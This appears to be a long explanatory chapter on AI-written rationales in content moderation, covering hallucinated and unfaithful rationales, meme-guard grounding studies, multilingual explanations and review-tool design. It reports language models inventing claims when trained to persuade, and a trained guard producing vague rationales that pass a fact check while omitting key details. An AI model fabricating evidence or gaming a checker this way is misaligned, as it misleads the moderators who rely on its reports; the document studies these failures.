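A second rationale helps a moderator only if both rationales describe the post correctly. If one mentions an earlier comment that nobody wrote, the moderator is weighing an argument that doesn't fit the actual thread.

### Four faults on one comment

Suppose a model labels the festival comment hateful and adds that the same user called Somalis "invaders" earlier in the thread. If the thread contains no such remark, the model has invented context. It can also invent content, for example by misquoting the comment as "They look like illegal aliens".

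A misreading is a wrong description of something that is really in the photograph. For example, a rationale might describe the dancers' silver masks as face veils and conclude that the comment mocks Muslim dress. This can be harder to notice than an outright invention, because a moderator who glances at the photograph will see something covering the dancers' faces.

A rationale can also cite a rule that the policy does not contain. For example, if a platform bans attacks on people because of their ethnicity but has no rule about comparing people to animals, a model might cite such a rule because it saw one in another platform's policy during training. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of more than 20 models, found that they struggle to apply supplied rules that contradict what they learned in training. It tested only the models' decisions, not the rules they cited, but a model that bases its decision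 on a remembered rule may well cite that rule too.

Any of these mistakes makes a rationale hallucinated, meaning that it states something not found in the post, its context or the policy. A rationale is unfaithful if it does not reflect what actually produced the model's label, even if everything it states is true. Suppose the prompt mentions that three users reported the festival comment. The model labels the comment "hateful" and explains that the word "aliens" presents immigrants as less than human. When a designer deletes the line about the reports and runs the prompt again, the label changes to "not hateful". The rationale was unfaithful because it omitted the reports, which had affected the label.

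*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a similar test of language models that grade summaries. When the researchers altered the labels that accompanied the summaries, the models often wrote explanations to fit the altered labels. More structured prompts reduced the problem, though the study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. The design of some moderation systems makes unfaithful rationales more likely. In *MoMoE*, GPT-4o explains a verdict that other models reached by voting, so it has to reconstruct their reasons.

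Free-text reasons about toxicity are harder to test, because an implied insult often has no single word that a researcher could change without changing the meaning. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore questioned three Llama models and one Ministral model about their own reasons, using five datasets. Each model first labelled a text as toxic or not and listed its reasons. The researchers then asked whether those reasons were enough and, if the model had labelled the text toxic, whether each reason was enough by itself. The first answers looked plausible, but the models' later answers often did not support the reasons they had given.

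This measures consistency, but a model could consistently defend a reason that played no part in its decision. Mothilal and colleagues also expect each reason for calling a text toxic to be sufficient alone, which is debatable. "It uses the word 'aliens'" and "the people shown are immigrants" make a case for calling the festival comment toxic only when taken together, so a model would be right to call each one insufficient.

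### False details and right labels

A model can label content correctly but give false reasons for the label. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal safety guards, which are models that decide whether a combination of image and text is harmful. One meme had a caption that joked about suicide as a way to avoid dying of COVID-19. A guard called Thyme labelled the meme harmful, as the dataset did. But Thyme misidentified a spray bottle in the picture as hand sanitizer, and its rationale was that the meme presented sanitizer as a vaccine. A moderator who noticed this mistake might reject the label, even though the caption made it correct.

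Another meme showed a public figure made up as a clown, with the caption "We're more Stupid than you give us Credit for." The guard described both the picture and the caption accurately but concluded that the meme was harmful because it mocked the person, whereas the dataset labeled it benign. A moderator could check every detail in the rationale without finding an error, because the mistake is in treating mockery of a public figure as harm. Some platforms might agree with the guard, so whether this counts as an error depends partly on the platform's policy.

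### Testing guards on memes

To measure such errors, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used four collections of memes, about COVID-19, American politics, women and LGBTQ+ people. They tested several methods of producing rationales on five vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In the simplest method, they asked the model to describe the meme, explain step by step whether it was harmful and then give a verdict.

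The grounding test removes the verdict and passes the rest of the rationale to a language model, which separates descriptions from opinions. It breaks each description into small facts, such as "the man holds a bottle". A vision-language model then checks whether the image supports each fact. If the image supports eight of a rationale's ten facts, the rationale's grounding score is 80%.

The attribution test asks whether the rationale explains the harm correctly. It uses only rationales that passed the grounding test, and a judge model that sees the text without the image must assume that every described detail is true. The test counts three errors:

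- over-flagging, where the rationale finds harm in a benign meme
- under-flagging, where it explains away harm in a harmful one
- mis-attribution, where it rightly calls a meme harmful but gets the target, the type of harm or the meme's stance wrong

The attribution score is 100% minus the average of the three error rates. For over-flagging and under-flagging, the judge is instructed to report an error only if no reasonable reader could accept the rationale's interpretation.

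These are the scores for the simplest method with a smaller and a larger version of the model Qwen2.5-VL:

| Memes about | Grounding, smaller model | Grounding, larger model | Attribution, smaller model | Attribution, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 73.3% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| American politics | 76.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 85.3% |
| Women | 81.4% | 80.6% | 75.9% | 89.4% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 75.7% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 80.5% |

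About a fifth to a third of the facts had no support in the image. The larger model described the memes slightly less accurately but interpreted them better. Newer models still had the grounding problem, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring between 71.8% and 78.4%.

One method made the labels more accurate but the descriptions worse. It turns the meme into a written description and then reasons about that text. With the larger model, it raised accuracy on the COVID-19 memes from 60.5% to 72.6% but lowered the grounding score from 69.1% to 59.1%. A platform that chose this method for its better labels would also give its moderators worse rationales.

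Mis-attribution was often the most common attribution error. When Qwen3-32B-VL correctly called LGBTQ+ memes harmful, it got the meme's stance wrong 33% of the time. The paper also concludes that guard models over-flag memes more often than they under-flag them. Its results for three newer models support this for COVID-19 and politics memes, but all three under-flagged memes about women more often than they over-flagged them. Qwen3-32B-VL, for instance, over-flagged 4.1% and under-flagged 17.5%.

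The factual errors were mostly about attributes and relations, such as a colour or who is holding what, and less often about whether something was in the picture. Some guards can crop or enlarge the image to check such details, but they seldom do so usefully. One of them, with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, used its tools on 21% to 28% of memes and selected an area smaller than 85% of the image on only 12% to 15% of memes.

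### Training for grounded rationales

Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained the smaller model to use its image tools when they help. Before training, they had a copy of the model explain each meme without tools and recorded the explanation's grounding score. During training, the model wrote several rationales for the same meme with the tools available. A rationale earned a bonus if its grounding score beat the recorded one by more than a set margin, and a penalty if it fell short by more than that margin. The model also earned rewards for the correct label, the right format and good grounding in general.

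The table gives averages over the four collections, calculated from the published scores:

| Training | Correct labels | Grounding | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Standard training without a grounding reward | 70.4% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Grounding reward without the tool comparison | 72.3% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| Full method | 74.4% | 96.3% | 81.0% |

Standard training improved the labels but slightly worsened the rationales. The full method nearly eliminated unsupported facts, as measured by the test, and labelled more memes correctly than the untrained model. Attribution improved much less and hardly changed on the politics memes (76.6% to 76.8%), so a model can learn to describe a meme accurately and still misjudge why it is harmful.

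The grounding results are probably inflated, because the same fact-checking procedure supplied the training reward and the final score. Training therefore rewarded any rationale the procedure accepts, including one that says less. One meme showed a man with a bottle of bleach and the words "I hear it kills the virus." Thyme mistook the bleach for cough drops and labelled the meme harmless. The newly trained guard labelled it harmful, but its rationale mentioned only "a political figure and a product". That rationale contains no false detail, but it omits the bleach, the detail a moderator most needs to notice.

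The checking model can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers could not read the small text in a meme, so they relied on the checker's verdict that the guard had misquoted it.

### Why fluent text hides the faults

A model writes invented details in the same confident prose as real ones, and specific details make a rationale look well researched. To find a mistake, a moderator would usually have to open a photograph or a thread, and they have little reason to do so if the label seems right.

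Some faults are easy to see in the text. *SMARTER* (2025) gives an example in which a model explains that a post meets the definition of hate speech and then labels it "Normal". Most faults are less obvious. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested explanations in Greek, French and English and had annotators rate content and fluency separately. Explanations of wrong classifications scored lower on content but remained acceptably fluent. A moderator who judges explanations by their fluency would miss the weaker content.

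Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, found that the way people rate texts affects which ones they prefer. They studied replies that encourage better discussion, not reasons for removing posts. They took professional replies from an American site where citizens discuss proposed regulations, and had Llama 3 reply to the same comments using instructions based on professional guidelines. Crowdworkers rated the replies individually on properties such as clarity, neutrality and whether they addressed problems in the comment. The generated replies scored higher on every property, and averaged 0.80 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.63 for the professional ones.

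When other annotators saw both replies together, they preferred the professional one in 43% of judgments and the generated one in 41%. They liked both in 15% and neither in 1%. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about six judgments in 300, so it is safer to call the result a tie. The researchers excluded an annotator who chose the generated reply in 98 of 100 pairs. Even so, a large advantage in separate ratings disappeared in direct comparison.

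The form of the generated replies probably explains part of that advantage. They were 37% longer on average, and their overall scores correlated less with whether they addressed the problems in a comment (0.57, compared with 0.72 for professional replies). In one exchange, a user had already mentioned the usual excuse for pirating *Game of Thrones*, that people could not get HBO. The generated reply praised the "fascinating analysis" and asked why people pirate the show, yet it scored 0.75 out of 1 for encouragement. A platform that asks moderators to rate rationales one at a time could reward form in the same way.

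Automatic scoring can favour form in another way. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained to predict which text people would prefer, to train a language model or select among its outputs. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models recognise good explanations of offensive posts. Four language models explained each post under three conditions: with the post alone, with a human judgment of how offensive it was, or with that judgment and human notes on the group and stereotype involved.

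In a check on 200 posts, crowdworkers tended to prefer explanations written with the notes to those written with only the offensiveness judgment. For offensive posts, they ranked the explanations written with the notes higher 59% of the time. Two widely used reward models ranked them higher only 23% and 28% of the time over the whole test set. Sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average. For the festival comment, a reward model might score "this may be disrespectful to some people" higher than a sentence that names Somalis and explains the insult.

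The researchers trained their own reward model on the assumption that explanations written with the notes were better, and it favoured those explanations 79% of the time. Their human rankings support this assumption only weakly. For offensive posts, people put the three explanations in the expected order 21% of the time, compared with 17% for random ordering.

In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI experts to rate how useful and trustworthy they expected written explanations of abusive-language labels to be, and asked again after showing them examples. Ratings of usefulness fell by 47.78% and trustworthiness by 64.32%. The explanations came from small models such as FLAN-T5 and Llama 2, which are now long out of date, and the newer Llama 3 impressed the crowdworkers in the discussion experiment. The experts most often complained of faulty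 logic and vagueness. Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that make sense to a person, while three wanted faithful ones, which reflect the model's own reasoning.

That preference is reasonable when a moderator is deciding about a single post. If "aliens" is an insult in this thread, the moderator can act on that argument regardless of what produced the model's label. Faithfulness matters more when a platform wants to know why its model keeps flagging the same community, because unfaithful rationales will lead investigators to the wrong cause.

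### Arguing for an assigned label

A dual rationale requires the model to defend two opposite labels, but the post may support only one of them. The model must then write a weak argument for the other, admit that it has none, or make something up. In the study by Palta and colleagues, GPT-4o's objection about Riley's blanket assumed something that the question did not state.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, counted the claims that models invented when arguing an assigned side. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported after each of three arguments how likely it was to convict. When the juror initially leaned strongly towards acquittal, the prosecutor invented about one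 claim per trial. After the researchers trained the prosecutor with rewards for changing the juror's mind, it invented more than six per trial.

The models playing prosecutors did not always recognise claims they had made up. They wrongly accepted more of these claims as true when the researchers asked in the middle of the trial than when they asked separately, so being in the role seems to make it harder to keep track of the evidence. Training also made the models worse at recognising what they had made up.

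These results are a reason for caution about dual rationales, but they do not show that assigning a side caused the models to invent claims in the first place. The same models were not tested on summarising the evidence neutrally, and a larger model might invent less. The effect of the training is clearer, and a platform that selected rationales by how often moderators followed them would create a similar incentive, since false claims were among the tactics most closely associated with changing the juror's mind. Logical arguments were also associated with success, so persuasion did not depend on false claims.

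Wei and colleagues best balanced persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. For a dual rationale, the equivalent guidance would let the model omit the argument for a label it cannot support. The omission would hint at the model's preferred label, but an invented argument would be worse.

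### Checks on a rationale

Designers can make a rationale easier to verify in several ways, and each leaves some faults in place:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the exact words of the post | Words that are not in the post | A wrong reading of real words, and errors about images |
| Link the policy clause | Rules that are not in the policy | A real clause that does not apply, or an exception left out |
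| Retrieve context with its source | Invented comments and background | A misreading of the source, and context that the search did not find |
| Withhold unsupported claims | Inventions and misreadings that the checker recognises | Wrong conclusions from true details, and the checker's own errors |

Software can check a quotation by searching the post for it. If the post says "aliens", a rationale that quotes "illegal aliens" would fail this check, but one that quotes "aliens" would pass even if it misinterpreted the word. For a photograph, the closest equivalent is to show the part of the image that the rationale relies on. A moderator who sees an enlarged view of a silver mask beside the words "face veil" can quickly correct the mistake.

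A link to the policy helps a moderator spot an invented rule, but the moderator still has to decide whether a real one applies. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) notes that free-form reasoning is hard to check against a policy's conditions. A rationale could make this easier by addressing each condition separately: whether the festival comment attacks anyone, whom it attacks and whether it does so because of their ethnicity. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, found that explanations of hateful memes often miss the violated policy or the target. Their remedy included first training a model on a policy manual and rewarding explanations that led it to a confident, correct label. This could also reward a false detail if it supported the correct label.

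Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the policy word for word after each decision. When two models disagreed about a post, two of the researchers judged which one had quoted better support for its decision. The researchers' agreement score was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models also relied on different parts of the policy. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the model that called it safe tended to cite the exceptions, which allow crude language that isn't an attack on anyone. A link to the policy should therefore open the exceptions along with the rule.

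It should also lead to the published policy, not the text in the prompt. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues used the model Claude Sonnet to help draft detailed rules from other documents. A model could quote such a draft accurately and still cite text the platform never wrote.

Retrieving the thread from the platform's records would show that nobody called Somalis "invaders". Retrieval can also preserve true background information that a strict grounding test would remove. One guard model identified a character in a picture from the comedy *Red Dwarf* and named the actor, Chris Barrie. Barrie did play the part, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the picture has no credits. A moderator could have confirmed the name if the model had attached a source.

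If the software withholds an unsupported claim but keeps the verdict, the moderator loses a useful warning. Someone who reads "cough drops" under a picture of bleach can see that the model misinterpreted the meme and can distrust its verdict. When a claim fails the check, the software should therefore have the model generate the label again.

None of the four checks detects an unfaithful rationale, because its statements can all be true. A designer has to test for unfaithfulness before moderators see the output, by removing the user reports or changing another cue and seeing whether the label changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

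## Rationales written in or translated into another language

Moderators can check a rationale against a post only if they can read the post, and platforms often lack people who can. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 news report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on English content, although only 9% of its users spoke English. A language model can partly make up for this shortage by explaining a Greek post in English, for example, but working across languages adds new ways for the explanation to be wrong.

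### One Greek word by three routes

The Greek word *aderfi* means "sister" or "nun", and people also use it as an insult for gay men. *Explain the Flag* gives it as an example of a word that depends on context. Suppose a man brings his boyfriend to a family wedding, and someone comments under the photograph, "Irthe kai i aderfi." This could mean "The sister came too", or it could be a jibe at one of the men. A rationale can reach the moderator by three routes:

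| Route | What the moderator might read | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the Greek and explains in English | "The comment calls one of the men a sissy." | The innocent reading | The strength of the English word |
| Software translates the post, and the model explains the translation | "The comment says that a sister attended, which is harmless." | The insult | A sister who may not exist |
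| The model explains in English, and software translates the explanation into Greek | "The comment calls one of the men a coward." | The link to sexuality | An accusation of cowardice |

On the first route, the model has access to both meanings, and the problem arises when it chooses an English word. *Explain the Flag* translates the insult both as "sissy" and as a much harsher slur. A moderator who sees the harsher translation may well choose a heavier penalty for the same comment.

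On the second route, translation removes the insult before the model reads the post. The rationale then describes the translation accurately, but not the original post. It can quote the translation word for word and pass an automatic quotation check, because the software compares the quotation with the same translation.

The third route serves moderators who do not work in English. In English, "sissy" can mean a coward, so the Greek version of the rationale may wrongly accuse the writer of calling someone a coward. A Greek-speaking moderator can see that the comment contains no such word. A moderator who works in Polish would depend on two steps between languages and could not check either of them.

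A reclaimed insult is even harder to handle. Suppose the writer is a gay friend of the couple and uses *aderfi* affectionately. The first route can preserve the affectionate meaning if the model finds the friendship in the thread and mentions it. On the second, translating the word as "sister" leads to the right decision by luck, while translating it as a slur makes affection look like abuse. On the third, a translator may turn "reclaimed slur" into "slur".

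### What an English explanation leaves out

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, tested the first route. One of their three tasks used HateXplain posts, machine-translated from English into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, labelled each post, copied out the words that supported the label and wrote an explanation. The models were instructed to write the explanation either in the post's language or in English.

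The researchers then masked the copied words and ran the model again. If the label changed, the words had mattered to it. The table gives the share of posts on which the label changed:

| Language of the post | Qwen, explaining in that language | Qwen, explaining in English | Llama, explaining in that language | Llama, explaining in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 71.4% | 52.0% | 88.4% | 67.6% |
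| Hindi | 61.6% | 56.7% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Arabic | 64.3% | 53.3% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Bengali | 66.8% | 61.3% | 81.0% | 78.8% |

When the models had to explain themselves in English, the accuracy of their labels changed by no more than one percentage point, but they pointed to words that mattered less to the label. The effect was large for Chinese and, with Llama, very small for the other languages. Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that English explanations of hate speech are a worse match for the words people highlighted. Their figures don't really support this, since the match worsened in four of the eight comparisons and improved in the other four.

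One Chinese post used a slur for a group, called its members trash and told them to get out of the city. When Llama explained its label in Chinese, it quoted the slur, and masking the quoted words changed the label from hate speech to offensive. When it explained in English, it quoted the rest of the post but not the slur, and referred only to "hostility toward a group". A moderator who relied on the English explanation would not learn that the post contained a slur, which matters if the platform has a separate rule about slurs.

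Larger models may do better. But all these posts were originally written in English, so the test contained few of the idioms that Chinese or Hindi speakers use, and those are probably harder to explain.

### Reviewers who cannot read the post

A moderator who cannot read Greek has to judge a Greek comment mainly from the translation and the rationale. This probably strengthens anchoring, because the moderator has little other evidence to correct a first impression. If the same model wrote the translation and the rationale, both may contain the same misreading and seem to confirm each other.

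This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have shown the same right and wrong rationales to people who can read a post and people who cannot, and compared how much each group's judgments changed. It rests partly on experiments in which one-sided explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes on logic questions but not on obscure facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the experiment that used obscure facts, 28 participants wrote afterwards that they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without an explanation. A post in an unknown language is more like an obscure fact than a logic question, because the reader cannot check the explanation against it.

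In the closest moderation experiment, Park and colleagues first gave two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, 16 Korean comments that GPT-4o had translated into English. The students judged whether each comment was offensive, with "I don't know" as an option, and were right 56% of the time. Both found a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" offensive. Korean annotators did not, because the phrase refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government and whom Koreans widely condemn. The translation was accurate but didn't convey that condemnation.

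In a second test, three people who were not Korean judged 12 comments, first with only the translation and then with added notes on the cultural background. GPT-4o wrote the notes from web searches and gave no verdict on the comments. Accuracy rose from 22% to 61%, or from 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36. Some of this rise may come from seeing the same comments twice, or from people no longer answering "I don't know", since guessing alone should give about 50%. Still, the notes clearly had a strong influence on people who couldn't read the original. Nobody tested the effect of incorrect notes.

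Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied a related problem outside moderation. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbour. Participants judged 20 translations, each first without help and then with one of four kinds:

| Help | Correct decisions with help | Changed from right to wrong |
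|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions about the text, answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The written assessment led people to abandon a correct decision more often than any other kind of help, even though it did not tell them what to decide. They rated it as helpful as the question table, although the table helped them more. The two most effective kinds of help gave people English texts to compare for themselves.

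There is also evidence against the inference. People who know they can't read something may be careful. Students in the first Korean study answered "I don't know" in a quarter of cases. People in the Spanish study kept a wrong decision more often than they switched to one, whatever help they had. But a review queue that offers only "remove" and "keep" doesn't let a careful moderator decline to decide.

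### Explanations in Greek, French and English

*Explain the Flag* instead examines a system that works in the language of the post. It has two parts. The first searches the post for derogatory words from a vocabulary built from Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, and passes each match to a language model with a description of the word's meanings. For *aderfi*, the model must decide whether the writer means "sister" or "nun" or is using the word as an insult. The second part asks the model whether the post attacks anyone because of their identity, whatever words it uses. The system flags the post if either part does. If both do, the model merges the two explanations.

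The researchers tested the system on 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets. Their 18 annotators worked with organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights or online safety. Three of them labelled each tweet, and the group then rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5. Content covered relevance, completeness and correctness, and fluency covered grammar and readability:

| Language | Content, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Fluency, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Content, smaller Llama-based model | Fluency, smaller Llama-based model |
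|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Greek explanations scored about a point lower than French ones on content, but only about half a point lower on fluency. Wrongly flagged tweets account for much of this gap. With Claude, annotators considered 92% of the flagged English tweets and 96% of the flagged French ones hateful, compared with 75% of the Greek ones. When the system had misclassified a text, its explanations tended to add irrelevant or excessive detail to justify the decision. Of the complaints about Claude's Greek explanations, 55% concerned irrelevant information, 20% excessive length, and fewer than 2% incorrect details.

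A long explanation full of true statements can be a sign of a mistake. The annotators could recognise the padding because they had read the tweets. Someone who reads the explanation in English and cannot read the Greek tweets may mistake the padding for thoroughness.

### Do models and native speakers point to the same words?

Three benchmarks compare the words that models give as evidence with the words that people chose. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, had three annotators per language mark the hateful words in Hindi, Telugu and English posts. They scored the overlap with F1, the combination of precision and recall:

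| Model | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 39.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.0% | 42.6% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 39.8% | 34.5% |

Llama's high score in Telugu is less impressive because the comments were so short. They averaged 6.5 words and the marked passages 3.1, so a model that marked every word of a typical hateful comment would score about 65%. In English, where the posts averaged 19 words, marking every word would score about 33%. The labels show the language gap more clearly, with GPT-4o correctly labelling 78.0% of the English posts, 64.8% of the Telugu ones and 54.6% of the Hindi ones. Rehman and colleagues suspect that the Telugu results also suffered because software had converted the comments from Latin letters into Telugu script.

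In one Hindi post, the writer invites anyone who feels offended (*mirchi lage*, an idiom) to comment, since "dogs are allowed to bark". Native speakers marked *mirchi lage*, "dogs" and "bark", but the models marked only "dogs". A rationale based on that word alone could still support the right label, but it would miss part of the insult.

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, asked a more difficult question. Annotators chose the moral ideas that a tweet appealed to, such as harm or betrayal, and highlighted the words that expressed them. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words that both sides chose divided by the number that either chose. This is a stricter measure than F1. If two people mark four words each and share two, F1 is 50% but this overlap is 33%. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

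| Model | English | Italian | Persian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 36.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 41.4% | 26.6% | 23.5% |

The passages highlighted by two Portuguese annotators overlapped by about 63%, so the models fell far short of human agreement in that language. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step lowered its Portuguese score to 9.9%. The other languages had only one annotator each, so a low score there may partly reflect that person's habits. Trager and colleagues also found that the models highlighted much longer passages than people did, which lowers the overlap even when those passages include the key word.

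The newest benchmark, Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, covers 1,200 Persian posts and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.6. Its scores are higher, but another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, supplied the reference answers. Two native speakers independently annotated a sample of 100 posts, and the first author settled their disagreements. The table uses the same overlap measure as the Portuguese study:

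| Comparison | Words showing the target | Words showing the hateful tactic | Words showing the moral appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two native speakers with each other | 73.2% | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemini with the settled human answers | 86.5% | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Eight other models with Gemini | 45.2–72.4% | 46.4–75.0% | 28.7–56.4% |

Gemini's close match with the human answers makes it a reasonable reference for highlighted words, although the way the first author settled disagreements may have improved the match. It is a less convincing reference for free text. Kalhor and colleagues also asked for a short description of the harmful message behind each post, and scored similarity of meaning out of 100. The two native speakers scored 58.8 against each other, while all eight models scored higher against Gemini, up to 74.5. Models may describe hate speech in similar ways, so agreement among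 them is weak evidence that a Persian speaker would give the same reason.

All these figures measure overlap with reference answers, not effects on reviewers. A rationale can cite the same word a native speaker would and still be wrong about what it implies, while missing an idiom may do no harm if the rest of the post is plainly abusive.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to show the original beside the translation. This helps a moderator who reads some Greek, and lets others look up a word or ask a colleague. Someone who reads no Greek would learn more from a second translation by a different system. If one version has "sister" and the other has a slur, the moderator can see that the rationale depends on how the word is translated. The back-translation that worked in the Spanish study, where participants could read the original, would not help this moderator, because it would produce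 more Greek text that they cannot read.

Marking uncertain terms would address the ambiguity of *aderfi*, with a note such as "can mean 'sister', 'nun' or an insult for gay men". In the Spanish study, error highlights did not significantly improve decisions, but they appeared on text the participants couldn't read. They might work better for a moderator, who would see them on the English translation. The notes on Korean culture are more encouraging, because they explained a term without deciding the case.

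Such notes depend on a source that includes the word. The vocabularies in *Explain the Flag* have 3,904 English entries and 288 Greek ones, and Wiktionary is sometimes slow to record that a community has reclaimed an insult. If new slang has no note, a moderator may assume that it is harmless.

A warning may also be less effective in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models hedged more often in Japanese than in English, yet Japanese participants were 1.5 times as susceptible to overreliance. They were more willing to follow an answer despite the hedge. Even an accurate translation of "this may be an insult" may therefore not make readers as careful as the original does.

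Sending the post to a native speaker removes the need for a translated rationale. Even with cultural notes, the non-Korean participants were right on 68% to 82% of a set of difficult comments, while Korean annotators averaged 89% on the whole dataset. The comparison favors the Korean annotators because their set included easier comments and their own votes had decided the correct answers. Native speakers also disagree with each other. In *Explain the Flag*, at least one annotator said yes and another no on 29% of the English tweets and 22% of the Greek ones.

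The main obstacle is the number of people needed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce users' exposure to hateful tweets in German, but that Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. This is partly because detection models perform worse in Arabic, so moderators must review more posts to find the hateful ones.

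A platform could reserve native speakers for posts on which the model is unsure, but it would miss some of the model's mistakes. Park and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on 171 Korean comments and sent people only the 28 on which the runs disagreed. The runs agreed on the other 143 but were wrong on 31 of them. All three Korean annotators had agreed on the right answer for 14 of those 31. Checking a random sample of the posts on which the model seems sure would help to find such errors.

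Where native speakers are available, the model can write its rationale directly in the language of the post. This avoids translating the explanation, and tests by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quoted evidence will be closer to what produced the label. The Greek ratings show that this doesn't guarantee a good explanation, but a Greek-speaking moderator can at least see when a rationale gives *aderfi* the wrong meaning. A supervisor who reads no Greek could still receive an English version. Banerjee and colleagues recommend treating such versions as summaries for communication and checking the model's reasons in the original language.

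## What makes a rationale advisory

A Greek-speaking moderator who sees that a rationale is wrong about the meaning of *aderfi* still has to overrule it. If the review tool preselects "remove" and requires a paragraph of explanation to change it, a tired moderator may let the mistake stand.

A rationale is advisory if the reviewer can ignore or contradict it without extra work or penalty. A notice reading "AI suggestion, for guidance only" is not enough. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators adopted many of GPT-4's labels even when a heading attributed them to AI.

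### Five choices in the review tool

Whether a moderator can disagree freely depends on five choices, which a designer can make separately. For the festival comment, with a model that favours removal, they look like this:

| Choice | Advisory | Not advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the rationale | The moderator can decide without opening it | The decision buttons stay locked until the moderator opens it |
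| Starting label | "Keep" and "remove" both start blank | "Remove" starts ticked |
| Work of disagreeing | Both verdicts take the same clicks and the same written reason, or none | Only a moderator who contradicts the model has to write a reason |
| The model's text | The moderator writes any reason the platform needs | One click submits the rationale as the moderator's own reason |
| Performance scores | Scores compare verdicts with labels from people who saw no model output | Scores count how often the moderator agrees with the model |

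Whether a rationale is advisory depends on how much more effort it takes to disagree with it than to agree. A tool that makes everyone write a reason is slow, but it does not favour the model. Adding a button that lets moderators submit the rationale as their own reason does favour the model, because agreeing then takes one click while disagreeing still means writing a paragraph. Suppose a moderator's target is 2,160 posts in a six-hour shift, or one every ten seconds, and they disagree with the model on 5% of them. If each disagreement takes 30 seconds to justify, they need 54 minutes of the shift to write the reasons.

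Scoring moderators on agreement with the model can undo the other four choices. If the model is wrong on 10% of posts, a moderator who decides every post correctly scores 90%, while one who accepts every model verdict scores 100%. A platform that grades moderators against the majority verdict of their colleagues still indirectly rewards agreement with the model if those colleagues saw the same rationale.

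### Hard cases for the definition

An optional rationale is advisory and useful only if the platform gives moderators time to read it. Suppose the tool shows the label "hateful", puts the rationale behind a button and allows ten seconds per post. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word rationale takes all ten seconds to read. Calabrese and colleagues found that professional moderators at Snapchat took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and even the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds with the post alone. Under the ten-second quota, a moderator has time to accept the label but usually not to check it, which makes it harder to contradict the model. Hiding the label as well would remove that pressure, but then few moderators would use the rationale.

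A tool can also let moderators disagree with a single click but send every post on which they disagree to a second reviewer, so they may expect questions from a supervisor. Prisons in Catalonia have a similar rule for RisCanvi, a system that estimates an inmate's risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that an official who changes an estimate needs another person to validate the change, and that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The rule may discourage disagreement, but establishing that would require a comparison group that works without it. The 3.2% figure also does not show how often officials should disagree. Only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi rates as high risk reoffend, but that figure leaves out everyone with a lower rating.

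Second reviews protect users from careless decisions, so a platform has good reason to keep them. It can select posts for second review at random or by what is at stake, for example by rechecking every account suspension, regardless of what the model recommended. This also catches mistakes that the model and the moderator share, which reviews triggered only by disagreement between them would miss.

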